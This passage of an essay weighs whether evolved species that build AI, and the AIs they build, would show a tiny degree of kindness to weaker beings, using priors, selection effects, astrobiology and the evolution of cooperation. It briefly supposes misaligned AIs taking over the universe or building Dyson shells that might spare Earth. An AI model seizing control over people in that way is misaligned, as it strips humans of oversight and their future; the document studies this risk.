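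Donors do have other motives for giving much of the money. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, including payments from European Union institutions, which is more than the OECD's donors gave directly to all of sub-Saharan Africa. European governments have their own reasons for wanting Ukraine to survive. Aid is also easy to cut. It fell by 23.1% after inflation in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and the United States cut its own aid by more than half. Still, if aid kept falling at that rate and world output stayed the same, aid would take 28 years to fall to one millionth of world output.

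A bigger problem is that the people who receive aid are human. A species could be generous to its own poor and give nothing to outsiders, and the sea-dwellers would be outsiders to us. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought Christiano greatly overestimated human kindness for this reason. He wrote that people's concern depends on whom they count as their own, and that it has often been zero for animals and other groups of humans.

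Animals are therefore a better test. UNEP recommends spending on nature largely because people and their economies depend on healthy ecosystems, so the $220 billion is not all kindness to animals. But only one dollar in about 1,900 has to go to animals for their own sake to reach a millionth of world output. Money for animal shelters and wildlife hospitals would also count.

People also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, or about ten per person, according to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*. Including fish more than doubles the total. The number of fish is much less certain because the UN's food agency publishes only the weight of the catch, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day*.

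These numbers don't contradict Christiano's claim, because a millionth is such a small share. If people spent a millionth of world output on the land animals they slaughter, each animal would get about a seventh of a cent. A weak species that humans had no use for would probably do much better than one they wanted to eat.

### Whether spending measures kindness

Soares objected that people do what they think is good for the weak, which may not be what the weak want. This mismatch made him suspicious of every argument of the form "we've seen it arise once".

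Citing spending figures doesn't answer him. Suppose a village wants a road and a donor builds a school there instead. The accounts record a gift, but the donor followed her own idea of what the village needs. If she had given the villagers the money and let them choose, the same sum would be much better evidence of kindness in Christiano's sense.

Financial accounts also omit much kindness. A landowner who leaves a wood standing because badgers live in it forgoes the money from selling the timber, but the accounts show no payment. This omission is serious because a weak species mostly needs restraint from a strong one. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson shell to let sunlight reach Earth would similarly be giving up energy.

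Even when people act for others, their reasons may be mixed. Christiano admitted that kindness is hard to distinguish from thinking "our positions could have been reversed, so how would I want them to treat me?" He didn't think the difference mattered much here, as long as nobody counts the same motive twice.

Ordinary behaviour gives some evidence against Soares. People put out food that birds like and leave hedgehogs alone, and few of them want to change the animals' values. He could reply that this is because they lack the means. His claim is about what humans would do if they could remake another species, and nobody has been in that position. So it's fairly safe to say that humans now give more than a millionth to weak agents in some form, but it's less certain that a much more powerful humanity would give them a millionth in the form they want.

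### What one kind species does to the odds

Let *p* again be the fraction of builder species that are kind. If every value of *p* is equally likely, the chance that one species is kind is 1/2, and the chance that two are both kind is 1/3. So once we find that one is kind, the chance that the next one is also kind is (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3.

This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession. If *s* out of *n* observed cases have a property, the rule puts the probability that the next case has it at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With one species observed, and that one kind, the probability is 2/3. It would be 3/4 if we had observed two species and both were kind, and 11/12 if we had observed ten and all were kind.

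We could instead use the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) and so gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and near 1. It also starts with a 1/2 chance that a species is kind, but one kind species raises that to 3/4. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, preferred this prior for a similar problem in astronomy. He also described the more extreme Haldane prior, which reflects the intuition that the laws of nature probably make a thing happen almost everywhere or almost nowhere, because it would take a coincidence for them to make it happen about half the time. Under the Haldane prior, one kind species would make us certain that the next is kind, which is absurd.

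All these priors belong to the Beta family or are limits of it. A Beta prior has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which work like counts of kind and unkind species already observed. The starting probability that a species is kind is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after we observe one kind species it becomes (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

| Starting belief about *p* | Chance that a species is kind, at the start | Chance for the next species, after one kind one |
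|---|---|---|
| Uniform, or Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% |
| Jeffreys, or Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 75% |
| *p* is exactly 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 9.5% |
| Beta(0.05, 0.95) | 5% | 52.5% |
| All species are kind (5%) or none are (95%) | 5% | 100% |

The last four rows all start at 5%, but after one observation they range from 5% to 100% because their starting beliefs differ in how spread out they are. If *m* is the average value of *p* and *v* is its variance, the chance for the next species after the observation is *m* + *v*/*m*. The same variance therefore raises the chance more when the average is small.

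Someone with the Beta(1, 19) prior is fairly sure that kindness is uncommon but not extremely rare. She puts about 97% of her probability on values of *p* between 0.1% and 20%, and thinks the chance that most species are kind is about one in 500,000. Observing one kind species shifts her probability toward higher values of *p*, but she gave large values so little probability beforehand that they remain unlikely.

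A person with the Beta(0.05, 0.95) prior is much less sure. He thinks there is an even chance that fewer than one species in a million is kind, but he also gives nearly 4% to the possibility that most species are. When the only species he can examine turns out to be kind, he almost rules out the tiny values of *p*, because they would make that result an enormous coincidence. His updated distribution is close to uniform.

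So two people can agree that kindness has a 5% chance, look at the same humans, and end up at 9.5% and 52.5% without either making a mistake. The human example can't show whose prior was better, because both gave it the same probability.

A coin example shows why a second case would help. In *Three Problems in Formal Epistemology*, Knab (2018) imagined a coin that is either an ordinary fair one or a natural formation found in a fissure. Nobody knows how the geological coin is weighted, so every weighting is equally likely. A single head has a probability of 1/2 either way, so it is no evidence about which coin we have. Two heads in a row have a probability of 1/4 if the coin is fair and 1/3 if it is geological, so they favour the geological coin.

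Knab was answering the philosopher Roger White, who thought scientists had no good reason to look for an explanation of life's origin beyond luck. White argued that blind physical forces are no more likely than chance to favour something just because we find it marvellous. A sceptic could say the same about kindness. Knab replied that evidence can point to a bias before anyone has any idea what causes it. In the coin example, nobody had any reason to expect a bias towards heads. But the evidence for that bias comes from repeated tosses, and we have observed only one technological species.

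The figures in the table also all assume that humans are kind in the relevant sense. If Soares is right that they aren't, we have observed one unkind species, and the uniform prior gives the next one a 1/3 chance of being kind. Someone who is 80% sure that humans qualify should average the two results using that weight, which gives 60%. If she is only 50% sure, her estimate stays at 50%, where it was before she considered humans.

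### Who gets to ask

Christiano said that no selection effect undermines the inference from human kindness to kindness in other species that build AI. That is true if unkind AI-building species ask about kindness as often as kind ones do. If they ask less often, a species that finds itself asking is more likely to be kind than a typical AI-building species.

It matters where the unkind species drop out. Perhaps building AI takes so much cooperation that species without any concern for others never manage it. Then human kindness would tell us little about evolved species in general, but the species question is only about the ones that build AI. The sea-dwellers have got as far as we have, so they would have been through the same filter. (Such a filter might select for cooperation without selecting for kindness, since partners can also cooperate because each of them expects to gain.)

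The inference is weaker if unkind species build AI and then don't ask. Suppose 20 of 100 builder species are kind, and that kind species always ask while unkind ones ask half the time. Then all 20 kind species ask, and so do 40 of the 80 unkind ones. A third of the species that ask are kind, even though only a fifth of builder species are.

If a fraction *p* of builder species are kind, and unkind species ask half as often as kind ones, the kind fraction among those that ask is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). If we start with a uniform prior over *p* and learn that our own species, which asks, is kind, the chance that another builder species is kind is 63%. Without the selection effect, it would be 67%. If unkind species ask a tenth as often as kind ones, the chance is 56%. If they never ask, it stays at 50% and we learn nothing from our own kindness, because any species that asks would find itself kind.

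The Beta(0.05, 0.95) prior is similarly robust. If unkind species ask half as often as kind ones, observing one kind species raises its mean from 5% to 47%, compared with 52.5% if both asked equally often.

A moderate selection effect does so little because the observation is strong evidence to begin with. If all species ask the question, our being kind favours a world where every builder species is kind over one where only one in a hundred is, by 100 to 1. If unkind species ask half as often as kind ones, the ratio is still about 50 to 1. The evidence mostly disappears only if unkind species hardly ever ask. If they ask at a hundredth of the rate of kind species, the ratio is about 2 to 1.

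An unkind species would have as much reason as any other to wonder whether its AI would spare it. But its members might picture this only in terms of threats and bargains, because they had never seen anyone spare a creature for the creature's own sake. A few would probably still think of that possibility, much as humans can imagine minds that care only about paperclips. So if we guess how often unkind species would ask the question, a rate of a half or a tenth seems easier to defend than zero, though nobody has any data.

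Kindness could also affect how many individuals ask the question. Suppose kind species last longer and so have ten times as many members who ask it. If each of us should reason as though we were picked at random from everyone who asks, our chance of being in a kind species is higher than the fraction of species that are kind. Philosophers dispute this way of reasoning, but if it is right, the calculation is the same as when unkind species ask a tenth as often, and the answer is again 56%.

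### The same problem with the origin of life

Astronomers studying the origin of life also have only one example to reason from. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many people have concluded from this that life starts easily wherever conditions are right.

Life started early on Earth, but evolution then took nearly four billion years to produce observers. If evolution always takes about that long, only planets where life started early have observers by now. We would therefore see an early start in our own planet's history even if life almost never starts.

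The physicist Brandon Carter made a similar argument in 1983. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) describes his model, in which intelligent life has to get through a number of very improbable "hard steps". The paper notes that even one such step could make intelligent life extremely rare, because the model sets no lower limit on a step's probability. We would find intelligent life on Earth whether it was rare or common elsewhere.

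Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how strongly life's early start supports the view that life begins easily. In their optimistic case, life began within 0.2 billion years of Earth becoming habitable, and it had to begin within 3 billion years for anyone to be here by now. If life starts very easily, it will almost certainly start in the first 0.2 billion years. If it is extremely rare, then on the few planets where it starts in time, it is equally likely to start at any point in the 3 billion years, so one in 15 of them will have a start as early as ours. The early start therefore favours easy life by at most about 15 to 1. With their most conservative dates, the ratio is 1.1 to 1.

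They then tried three priors for the rate at which life starts. One treats every rate up to a maximum as equally likely and leads to the conclusion that life starts readily. Another treats every average waiting time as equally likely and leads to the conclusion that life hardly ever starts. In both cases, taking Earth's history into account barely changes the prior.

Spiegel and Turner preferred a third prior, which treats every power of ten for the rate as equally likely. With this prior, the early start does shift the answer towards life starting easily. It still leaves a 12% chance that life starts less than once per billion years, even with a minimum rate of once per thousand billion years. Lowering that minimum makes very small rates more probable. They considered minimums as low as one origin of life in the whole observable universe, and found that the data could not rule out life being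 that rare.

Kipping reached a more optimistic result in 2020, partly because he asked a narrower question. He compared only two extremes, that life would nearly always start quickly if we reran Earth's history, and that it would nearly always start slowly. He also estimated how long intelligence takes to evolve, whereas Spiegel and Turner had tried a few fixed values. The ratio in favour of a quick start is at least *T*/2*t*, where *T* is how long Earth stays habitable and *t* is the time until the first evidence of life. With *T* at 5.3 billion years and *t* at 0.94 billion, based on undisputed fossils, the minimum ratio is 2.8. More controversial traces of carbon put *t* at 0.3 billion years, which raises the minimum to 8.7.

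The ratio hardly depends on the prior. When Kipping averaged over the unknown rate of intelligence, using the carbon date, the Jeffreys prior gave 9.5 and the uniform prior 9.6. But the ratio only measures how far the evidence should shift someone's view. A person who starts out thinking slow life is 1,000 times more likely than fast life should still think it is over 100 times more likely after seeing evidence with a ratio of 8.7. Kipping found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare.

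In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), Kipping strengthened the case that life starts quickly by using a newer estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. This raises the ratio to 13. He warned that the date may be wrong and that planets like the early Earth may be rare.

The human example is better evidence about how common kindness is than the existence of life on Earth is about how common life is. We could only have found ourselves on a planet with life, but as far as anyone knows, we could have turned out unkind. If every species that builds AI asks whether others are kind, human kindness favours "nearly all of them are kind" over "one in a thousand is" by about 1,000 to 1. That is far stronger evidence than astronomers get from the date of the first fossils. Even if unkind species ask only a tenth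 as often as kind ones, the ratio is still about 100 to 1.

Astronomers have a better chance of finding a second example, though. Spiegel and Turner calculated that finding life that arose independently, on Mars for instance, would make it much less probable that life arises at a very low rate. We were bound to find life on our own planet but not on any other, so a second case would be free of the selection effect. The equivalent for kindness would be another technological species. Our animal relatives share too much of our history to count as an independent example.

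### From 50% to 10%, but not to 0.1%

In Soares's paraphrase of Christiano's argument, someone who has seen kindness arise in humans starts by estimating about a 50% chance that it will arise again. Arguments about the accidents of human history might bring this estimate down to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

The 50% estimate is more cautious than it sounds. Laplace's rule starts at 50% and rises to 67% after one kind species, so anyone who says 50% at that stage must have started lower. A Beta(1, 2) prior rises from 33% to 50%, and a Beta(0.05, 1.05) prior rises from under 5% to 50%. A person can therefore reject Zhang's starting figure of 50% and still accept 50% after counting humans.

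Lowering the probability that another species is kind from 50% to 10% takes evidence that is nine times as likely if the species is unkind as if it is kind. Lowering it to 0.1% takes evidence that is 999 times as likely. The evidence offered is that human kindness seems to have come from a string of accidents. But people could probably tell a story like that about any human trait, including traits that are common elsewhere. If the story would be almost as easy to tell in a universe full of kind species, it can't be 999 times as likely in a universe without them. Even a factor of nine seems too high for a list of accidents alone.

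Evidence about how the accidents work could be much stronger. Suppose biologists found that concern for strangers depends on a brain structure that evolved once, by an improbable mutation, and that nothing else could produce that concern. That could justify a very low figure. The limit in Soares's paraphrase therefore applies only to the kind of argument he and Christiano were discussing.

Someone might instead arrive at 0.1% after seeing humans by starting with a low estimate. With a Beta prior, *a* and *b* must then add up to at least 999, as if she had already examined 999 species and found hardly any kindness. For an estimate of 10%, they need to add up to only 9. Background knowledge might plausibly be worth nine observations, but it is hard to see how it could be worth a thousand when nobody has observed any alien species.

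Being almost sure that kindness is rare is not enough either. Suppose she gives 99% to the view that one in a thousand species that build AI is kind, and 1% to the view that all of them are. After learning that humans are kind, she should raise the second view to 91%. For her estimate that another such species is kind to stay near 0.1%, she would have to start by giving the second view no more than about one chance in a million.

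However, the participants did not disagree that much about other species. The 10% figure is only twice the 5% for kind aliens that Christiano attributed to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky later said he expected something like kindness to be somewhat common among evolved creatures, according to the 2024 forum post, whose author recalled this but could not find the link. Yudkowsky still expected almost none in AIs trained by present methods.

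## Whether evolution tends to produce kindness

Biologists know much about why animals on Earth help each other, which can replace some of the guesswork about other species. If helping evolves only under rare conditions, humans were probably lucky to evolve it. If it evolves wherever the same animals meet repeatedly, many species that build AI probably evolved it too. But a species whose members often help each other can still lack kindness, because most help goes to relatives and partners.

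### Why animals help each other

Helping can spread by natural selection even though an animal that gives away food has less for its own young. In 2006 the biologist Martin Nowak described five ways this can happen, and *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies them to tumours. In the table, *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *b* is the number the recipient gains. The formulas come from the simplest models.

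| Mechanism | Helping can spread if | Who gets no help |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | relatedness *r* is above *c*/*b* | Non-relatives |
| Direct reciprocity | the chance *w* of meeting again is above *c*/*b* | Those who can't return a favour |
| Indirect reciprocity | the chance *q* of knowing someone's reputation is above *c*/*b* | Those whose treatment doesn't affect anyone's reputation |
| Spatial (network) selection | *b*/*c* is above the number of neighbours | Those outside the neighbourhood |
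| Group selection | *b*/*c* is above 1 + *n*/*m*, for *m* groups of up to *n* members | Rival groups |

The first condition is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so selection favours helping a sibling who gains more than twice what the helper loses. For a first cousin, with a relatedness of 1/8, the gain must be more than eight times the loss. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of worker ants, which are sterile but pass on shared genes by helping the queen. Complete strangers have a relatedness of zero, so no gain to them is large enough for selection to favour helping under this rule.

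Direct reciprocity can work between strangers if they are likely enough to meet again. Suppose two animals help each other at every meeting, and each gains *b* from being helped and loses *c* by helping. If there is a chance *w* of another meeting after each one, they meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average, so each gains (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A cheat that never returns help gains *b* only once, because the other animal then stops helping. Returning favours therefore gains an animal more than cheating if *w* is greater than *c*/*b*. If help is worth three times what the helper loses, the chance of meeting again has to be more than one in three.

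In indirect reciprocity, animals help those with a reputation for helping others. In a population of helpers, each one loses *c* and gains *b* per round. A cheat gets help only from those who haven't heard about him, so he gains *b*(1 − *q*) on average, where *q* is the chance that another animal has heard. Helpers do better than cheats if *q* is greater than *c*/*b*, so gossip can sustain helping even when the same animals don't meet repeatedly.

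A community also needs a rule for deciding who has a good reputation. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, let such rules compete in an evolutionary model, and a simple one emerged. Under this rule, individuals earn a good reputation by helping those with good reputations or refusing to help those with bad ones, and they earn a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Showing mercy to someone with a bad reputation therefore damages one's own. The rule doesn't cover creatures that have no reputation, so a species that lived by it could treat them as good, bad or irrelevant.

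The last two mechanisms depend on helpers being near other helpers. One participant in an earlier forum discussion, drawing on the philosopher Brian Skyrms, thought this clustering was the main reason humans are nice. Offspring tend to settle near their parents, so a helper's neighbours are probably helpers too. In species whose members copy successful individuals, those at the edge of a cooperative cluster can also see that their cooperative neighbours are doing well and imitate them.

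None of these mechanisms directly favours kindness in Christiano's sense, because a weak agent of another species isn't related to the helper, can't return a favour and doesn't belong to a group that competes alongside the helper's.

### From useful help to concern for strangers

Selection can give an animal a simple rule or feeling that usually makes it help when helping has an evolutionary benefit, even if the animal doesn't understand that benefit. The same rule may also make it help when there is no benefit. A reed warbler feeds whatever gapes in its nest, even a cuckoo chick that has pushed out the warbler's own eggs. Humpback whales sometimes drive killer whales away from seals, perhaps because they react to the sounds of a hunt without checking what the prey is. If kindness to the powerless evolved at all, it probably evolved in this way, from a rule that also applied where helping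 had no benefit.

Humans are often more generous than self-interest requires. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of diners who tip a waiter in a foreign town they will never visit again. The dictator game tests similar behavior in the laboratory. One person divides real money with an anonymous stranger she will never meet, and many people give some of it away. According to *Humans expect generosity*, about half of subjects also cooperate in other games they play only once.

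Researchers have two main explanations for human generosity. Some think that groups with generous norms outcompeted other groups, so much of this generosity comes from the norms of particular cultures. Others think it comes from the ordinary logic of exchange. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* describes this second view, in which people are generous on a first meeting because they might otherwise drive away a valuable future partner.

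Andrew Delton and colleagues simulated the second explanation in 2011. Their agents had to decide whether to cooperate with a partner, based on unreliable clues about whether they would meet again. The agents evolved to cooperate even when the clues pointed to a single encounter, because mistaking a long relationship for a single encounter was a much worse error than the reverse.

Refusing to help a potential partner can be a much bigger mistake than helping someone who never comes back. Suppose giving help loses 1 point, receiving it gains 3, and a partnership lasts for ten exchanges if it starts. A partnership is then worth 20 points to each side, while helping someone who doesn't return loses 1. Helping is better on average if the chance of a partnership is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A person could therefore be 95% sure that she will never see a stranger again and still do better on average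 by helping.

The experimental evidence fits the exchange explanation fairly well. People give less when the situation looks truly private, as we would expect if part of their generosity protects their reputation. When they favour members of their own group, they seem to do so because they expect group members to help each other. But people usually still give something in private. A supporter of group norms could reply that people have absorbed a norm so thoroughly that they follow it even without an audience.

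If generosity to strangers comes from repeated dealings and uncertainty, the sea-dwellers may well have it. They have pooled their knowledge over a long history, which is hard to do without dealing with the same individuals repeatedly. If it comes from norms that a few human cultures happened to adopt, we have much less reason to expect it.

The exchange explanation doesn't account for kindness to the powerless. People might meet a waiter again, but a farmer can be certain that a cow will never do him a favour. If people only calculated, they would be generous only to those who might repay them. Human concern for animals therefore suggests that selection gave us feelings that respond to need or suffering, whoever is in need.

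One forum contributor offered what he called a "just-so story" about how human kindness evolved. Animals first evolved to help relatives. Once they could recognise individuals and remember how each had behaved, they could trade favours, and gossip later gave each individual a public reputation. Being helpful then benefited the helper so reliably that human brains, and the ideas people passed on, came to favour helping everybody everywhere, which he thought was an overgeneralisation. He also noted that capuchin monkeys look for allies who are dominant over their opponents as well as friendly to themselves, so niceness alone doesn't win an animal many allies.

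Real concern might also do better than pretence. Soares, while arguing for the opposite conclusion, reported the observation that sociopaths have not taken over the human population. People are fairly good at noticing when a partner doesn't care about them, and they avoid such partners. If faking concern takes constant effort and often fails, selection may favour those who actually have it. Concern for the weak may also benefit them, because people judge a stranger's character partly by how he treats a dog or a child. This applies only where others are watching and dislike cruelty. A community that admired ruthlessness towards outsiders would reward that instead.

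But a sea creature whose skin changed colour with its intentions would have the kind of readable mind Soares described, and it could be a reliable partner without caring about anyone.

### The case for accident

Soares suggested in 2022 that wide concern for others depended on three conditions in our ancestors' history. They needed allies outside the family. They weren't clever enough to calculate what each act of help would gain them, so they relied on feelings that covered too many cases. They then developed too fast for natural selection to narrow those feelings. He was unsure how often all three conditions occur together in the history of an intelligent species.

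Suppose a gene for indiscriminate kindness reduces its carriers' offspring by 1% compared with a gene for kindness only to useful partners. In a simple model, selection reduces the gene's share of the population from 99% to 1% in about 900 generations, or 23,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Our species is much older than that, so indiscriminate kindness probably didn't reduce our ancestors' offspring by that much. If the reduction is only one offspring in a million, the same decline takes about 9 million generations, or 230 million years.

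A slightly harmful trait can also persist by chance. A population's effective size measures how strongly chance affects its genes, and geneticists often put it at about 10,000 for humans over much of their past. In a population of effective size *N*, selection has little effect on fitness differences smaller than about 1/(2*N*), which is one in 20,000 for humans. A trait that lowers fitness by one in a million has an effect 50 times smaller than that, so chance would matter more than selection. If the sea-dwellers had an effective population of ten million, selection could slowly remove the same trait.

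This weakens Soares's condition about speed for the tiny degrees of kindness Christiano had in mind. An animal that spends a very small share of its resources on the weak would usually have only a very small loss of offspring as a result, although the two quantities aren't the same. Weak selection can let such slight kindness persist, but something else has to produce it first.

Yudkowsky's list of human accidents includes trading favours, an inability to calculate kinship, empathy that grew out of the way we model ourselves, and religion. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, gives their account of how empathy arose. In this account, our ancestors competed in tribal politics and needed to predict who would betray them. Another ape's brain was too complicated to model from nothing, but each ape already had a similar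 brain of its own. So apes evolved the ability to predict what another individual would do by imagining being that individual, with the same knowledge and wishes. This imagining isn't fully separate from the ape's own feelings, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe.

The account gives us some reason to expect this in other species, though Yudkowsky and Soares called it a "glorious accident of mental architecture". The shortcut works because the predictor and the individual it predicts have the same kind of brain, as members of any evolved social species do. An alien species with complicated brains and rivals to outwit could have taken the same shortcut, and its members might wince too.

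Two gaps remain in the argument. An alien mind might separate predicting another's pain from feeling it more fully than humans do, since feeling a rival's pain is a handicap in a fight. And a brain that models others as copies of itself will work poorly on a very different creature. A sea-dwelling alien might share its neighbour's suffering but feel nothing when a human drowns, especially if it has no concept of drowning. Humans find it easier to sympathise with a dog than with a crab for much the same reason.

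According to the kinship argument, our ancestors couldn't tell exactly who was related to whom, so friendship, romantic love and love of family blurred into a general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined aliens who were better at mathematics than our ancestors when they began to live in large groups. Evolution might have given them precise instincts about who shares half of their ancestry and who shares an eighth. They could ally with relatives, or on terms that both sides explicitly understood, and never feel kinship with non-relatives.

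This seems possible, but the aliens would need good evidence of ancestry as well as clever brains, and they would need both early. Animals on Earth mostly identify kin by rough clues such as smell or a shared nest, so they sometimes treat strangers as kin.

Ant-like aliens are a stronger example because they could do without general goodwill. Worker ants are much more closely related to their queen than members of a human organisation of the same size are to each other. According to If Anyone Builds It, such a species would not need the broad sense of alliance and reciprocity that helped our ancestors. It could build cities and perhaps computers with a workforce drawn from one family. Soares imagined trading with ant-people who would kill humans and lay eggs in their corpses if a treaty backed by force did not stop them.

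So at least one kind of builder species could plausibly lack kindness. How much this lowers the odds depends on how many builder species are like ants, which nobody knows. Ants, termites and naked mole-rats all live in colonies with specialised breeders, so the pattern has evolved more than once. But none of them has come close to developing technology, and large brains on Earth have mostly evolved in other kinds of animal.

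Culture adds further accidents to the history of human kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing in heaven, played a part in ending most slavery. The belief may have spread because Christians sent missionaries to distant peoples. Yudkowsky and Soares read this history as showing that universal concern is fragile, though they would have liked to believe that people would have reached it anyway. They added that modern societies have hardly tested whether universalism lasts for a century or two without a deeply held religion.

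The claim about slavery is plausible, but the idea of universal concern was not confined to Christianity. The Chinese philosopher Mozi taught impartial care for everyone more than four centuries before Christ, and the Jains and Buddhists of ancient India extended concern to animals. These traditions didn't abolish slavery in their own societies, so the idea may be much easier to reach than the practice. Still, several human cultures reached the idea by different routes. Whether argument would lead other species to it is a separate question. A species can also pass Christiano's test with much less than universal concern, such as the kindness of people who left food for birds and beggars long before anyone campaigned against slavery.

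### Help in other lineages

If kindness depended on one unlikely sequence of human events, we should see nothing like it in other animals. *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* concludes from a range of studies that many species use valuable resources to help unrelated individuals. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for roost-mates that have failed to feed, including some unrelated ones.

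*Generalized Reciprocity in Rats* (Rutte and Taborsky, 2007) describes an experiment in which female rats were trained to pull a stick that delivered food to a partner. Rats that had recently received help from others pulled more often for a partner they had never met than rats that hadn't received help. Because the partner was a stranger, they couldn't have been repaying her or responding to her reputation.

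The rule "help anyone if someone has helped you" requires little brainpower. An animal needs only some lasting trace of having been helped, which could be as simple as a good mood, and doesn't have to recognise individuals or follow gossip. In a small group, a favour passed on this way has a fair chance of coming back to the animal that started it. The rule could therefore appear in species with quite different minds, and it already extends to strangers.

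But the result doesn't show that the rats cared whether the partner ate. They may have pulled because a previous success made them more active, or because they had learned that seeing another rat get food meant food was coming. The partner was also another rat, which could in principle pass help on. A truly powerless recipient, such as an animal of another species, would be a better test of kindness.

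Reindeer mothers sometimes nurse calves that aren't their own. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity* links this to two rules: helping those who have helped them, and helping anyone after receiving help. It also lists less generous ways cooperation can arise. Animals may benefit each other as a by-product of looking after themselves, or one may force or trick another into helping. A calf gets the same meal whether a female chooses to feed it or it steals milk while she is sleepy. So counting the species whose members help each other overstates how many have anything like concern.

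These examples are also less independent than they look. Rats, reindeer, bats, whales and humans are all mammals, and mammalian mothers have been feeding their young since before these lineages split. If concern for others grew out of care for infants, they are closer to one example than to five. Birds provide better evidence, because their parental care evolved separately from ours. In many bird species, and in some fish, young adults help to raise offspring that aren't theirs, though they are often related to the parents they help.

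The sea-dwellers never tend their eggs, so they could not develop kindness through parental care. They could still have learned to trade favours and keep track of reputations as adults, since neither requires parenting. But they might not already have a feeling for the small and helpless that reciprocity could extend to others.

### Whether evolution repeats itself

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life were replayed, it would come out quite differently each time, and humans might never evolve. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, argued that evolution repeatedly produces the same solutions because only a few designs work well, so something like us was likely to appear eventually. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, have similar camera-like eyes, although their common ancestor had nothing so elaborate.

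Richard Lenski's laboratory has run a small version of the experiment since 1988, with twelve populations of bacteria descended from the same ancestor and kept in identical conditions. All twelve came to grow faster than their ancestor. Only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in their flasks, when oxygen is present, and that took more than 30,000 generations. When researchers restarted this population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from the later samples, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely.

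Both men could cite this in their favour, because faster growth evolved every time and eating citrate almost never did. As with the branch points in the bullseye argument, much depends on which of the two kindness resembles. Helping relatives and trading favours look like faster growth, since they have evolved many times and we know roughly what conditions they need. Caring about every sentient being looks more like eating citrate. A trace of concern for the powerless lies somewhere in between. We can't say exactly where, because it may be a side effect of the common traits or may need a rare further step.

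Even Conway Morris's examples don't settle whether a trait will recur in a particular kind of animal. Eyes help almost any animal that lives in the light, whereas helping non-relatives is useful only to animals that meet again or can hear about each other. Builder species are likely to meet this condition more often than animals in general, because technology takes many generations of shared knowledge. (Ant-like species are the obvious exception, as they could do all their sharing within one family.)

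Some people go further and think that evolution inevitably trends towards niceness. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* advises anyone making decisions about AI on that basis to explain the theory to "a middle-aged evolutionary biologist with a reputation for quiet competence" and listen to the answer. The biologist would probably point to parasites, infanticide and the many successful species that never help strangers. But she might be much less dismissive of the claim that social animals with large brains often end up with slightly more concern for others than strictly benefits their fitness.

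### Estimates for aliens

Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) summarises an August 2023 online debate between Yudkowsky and the programmer George Hotz. Hotz said that if aliens came to Earth we would be dead, and he had not expected anyone to disagree. Yudkowsky answered that it depended on the aliens. If he knew nothing else about them, he might give them "something like a five percent chance of being nice".

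Christiano attributed the same 5% figure to Yudkowsky, but it is an estimate for a different question from Christiano's. Most people would call aliens who crossed interstellar space and met us nice only if they were fairly generous. A species that left us the sunlight and took everything else might not qualify, though it would easily pass a threshold of one trillionth. So Yudkowsky's 5% for nice aliens is compatible with a much higher figure for aliens with a tiny degree of kindness. One reader of the debate gave visiting aliens at least a 50% chance of being as wise about morality as the wisest humans. His main reason, that they would have discovered moral facts, is a claim about reasoning more than about evolution.

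Soares guessed in 2022 that most aliens would not be happy to meet us. He pictured many species as grudging trade partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and a smaller fraction as friendly. This is close to a direct answer to whether other evolved species would share something like kindness, and the answer is mostly no. He gave no percentage for the friendly fraction, but he guessed that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with AI, and he put the odds that many such species are conscious at 1 to 2 or 1 to 3.

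He also gave odds for how well the future would go in several cases. In one, humans never build superintelligence but keep control of the part of the universe they could reach. In another, humans also never build it, and he gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens take over, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans stay in control. If we assume that the misaligned AIs would nearly always leave a universe without consciousness, we can use these two sets of odds to estimate what he expected of the aliens themselves.

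| How the future turns out | Humans keep control, without superintelligence | A random alien species takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the best possible, or at least a great improvement on human life today | 82% | under 10% |
| Less good, but at least as good as filling space with fairly happy present-day lives | 3% | about 40% |
| Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 7% | between 25% and 30% |
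| The same, with little or no consciousness | 7% | about 20% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 1% | about 5% |

The alien column is approximate because the odds behind it were rounded. Soares described his numbers as very rough, unstable and off-the-cuff, and said he might revise them after a few more minutes of thought. The numbers also measure how much good the aliens would do by cosmopolitan standards, not whether they would spare anyone.

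The lowest figure comes from 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they would be saddened but not shocked to find that only 1% of the aliens they met cared about beings unlike themselves. They didn't give 1% as their estimate, and they were discussing concern for every sentient being, which is much more than Christiano's test requires.

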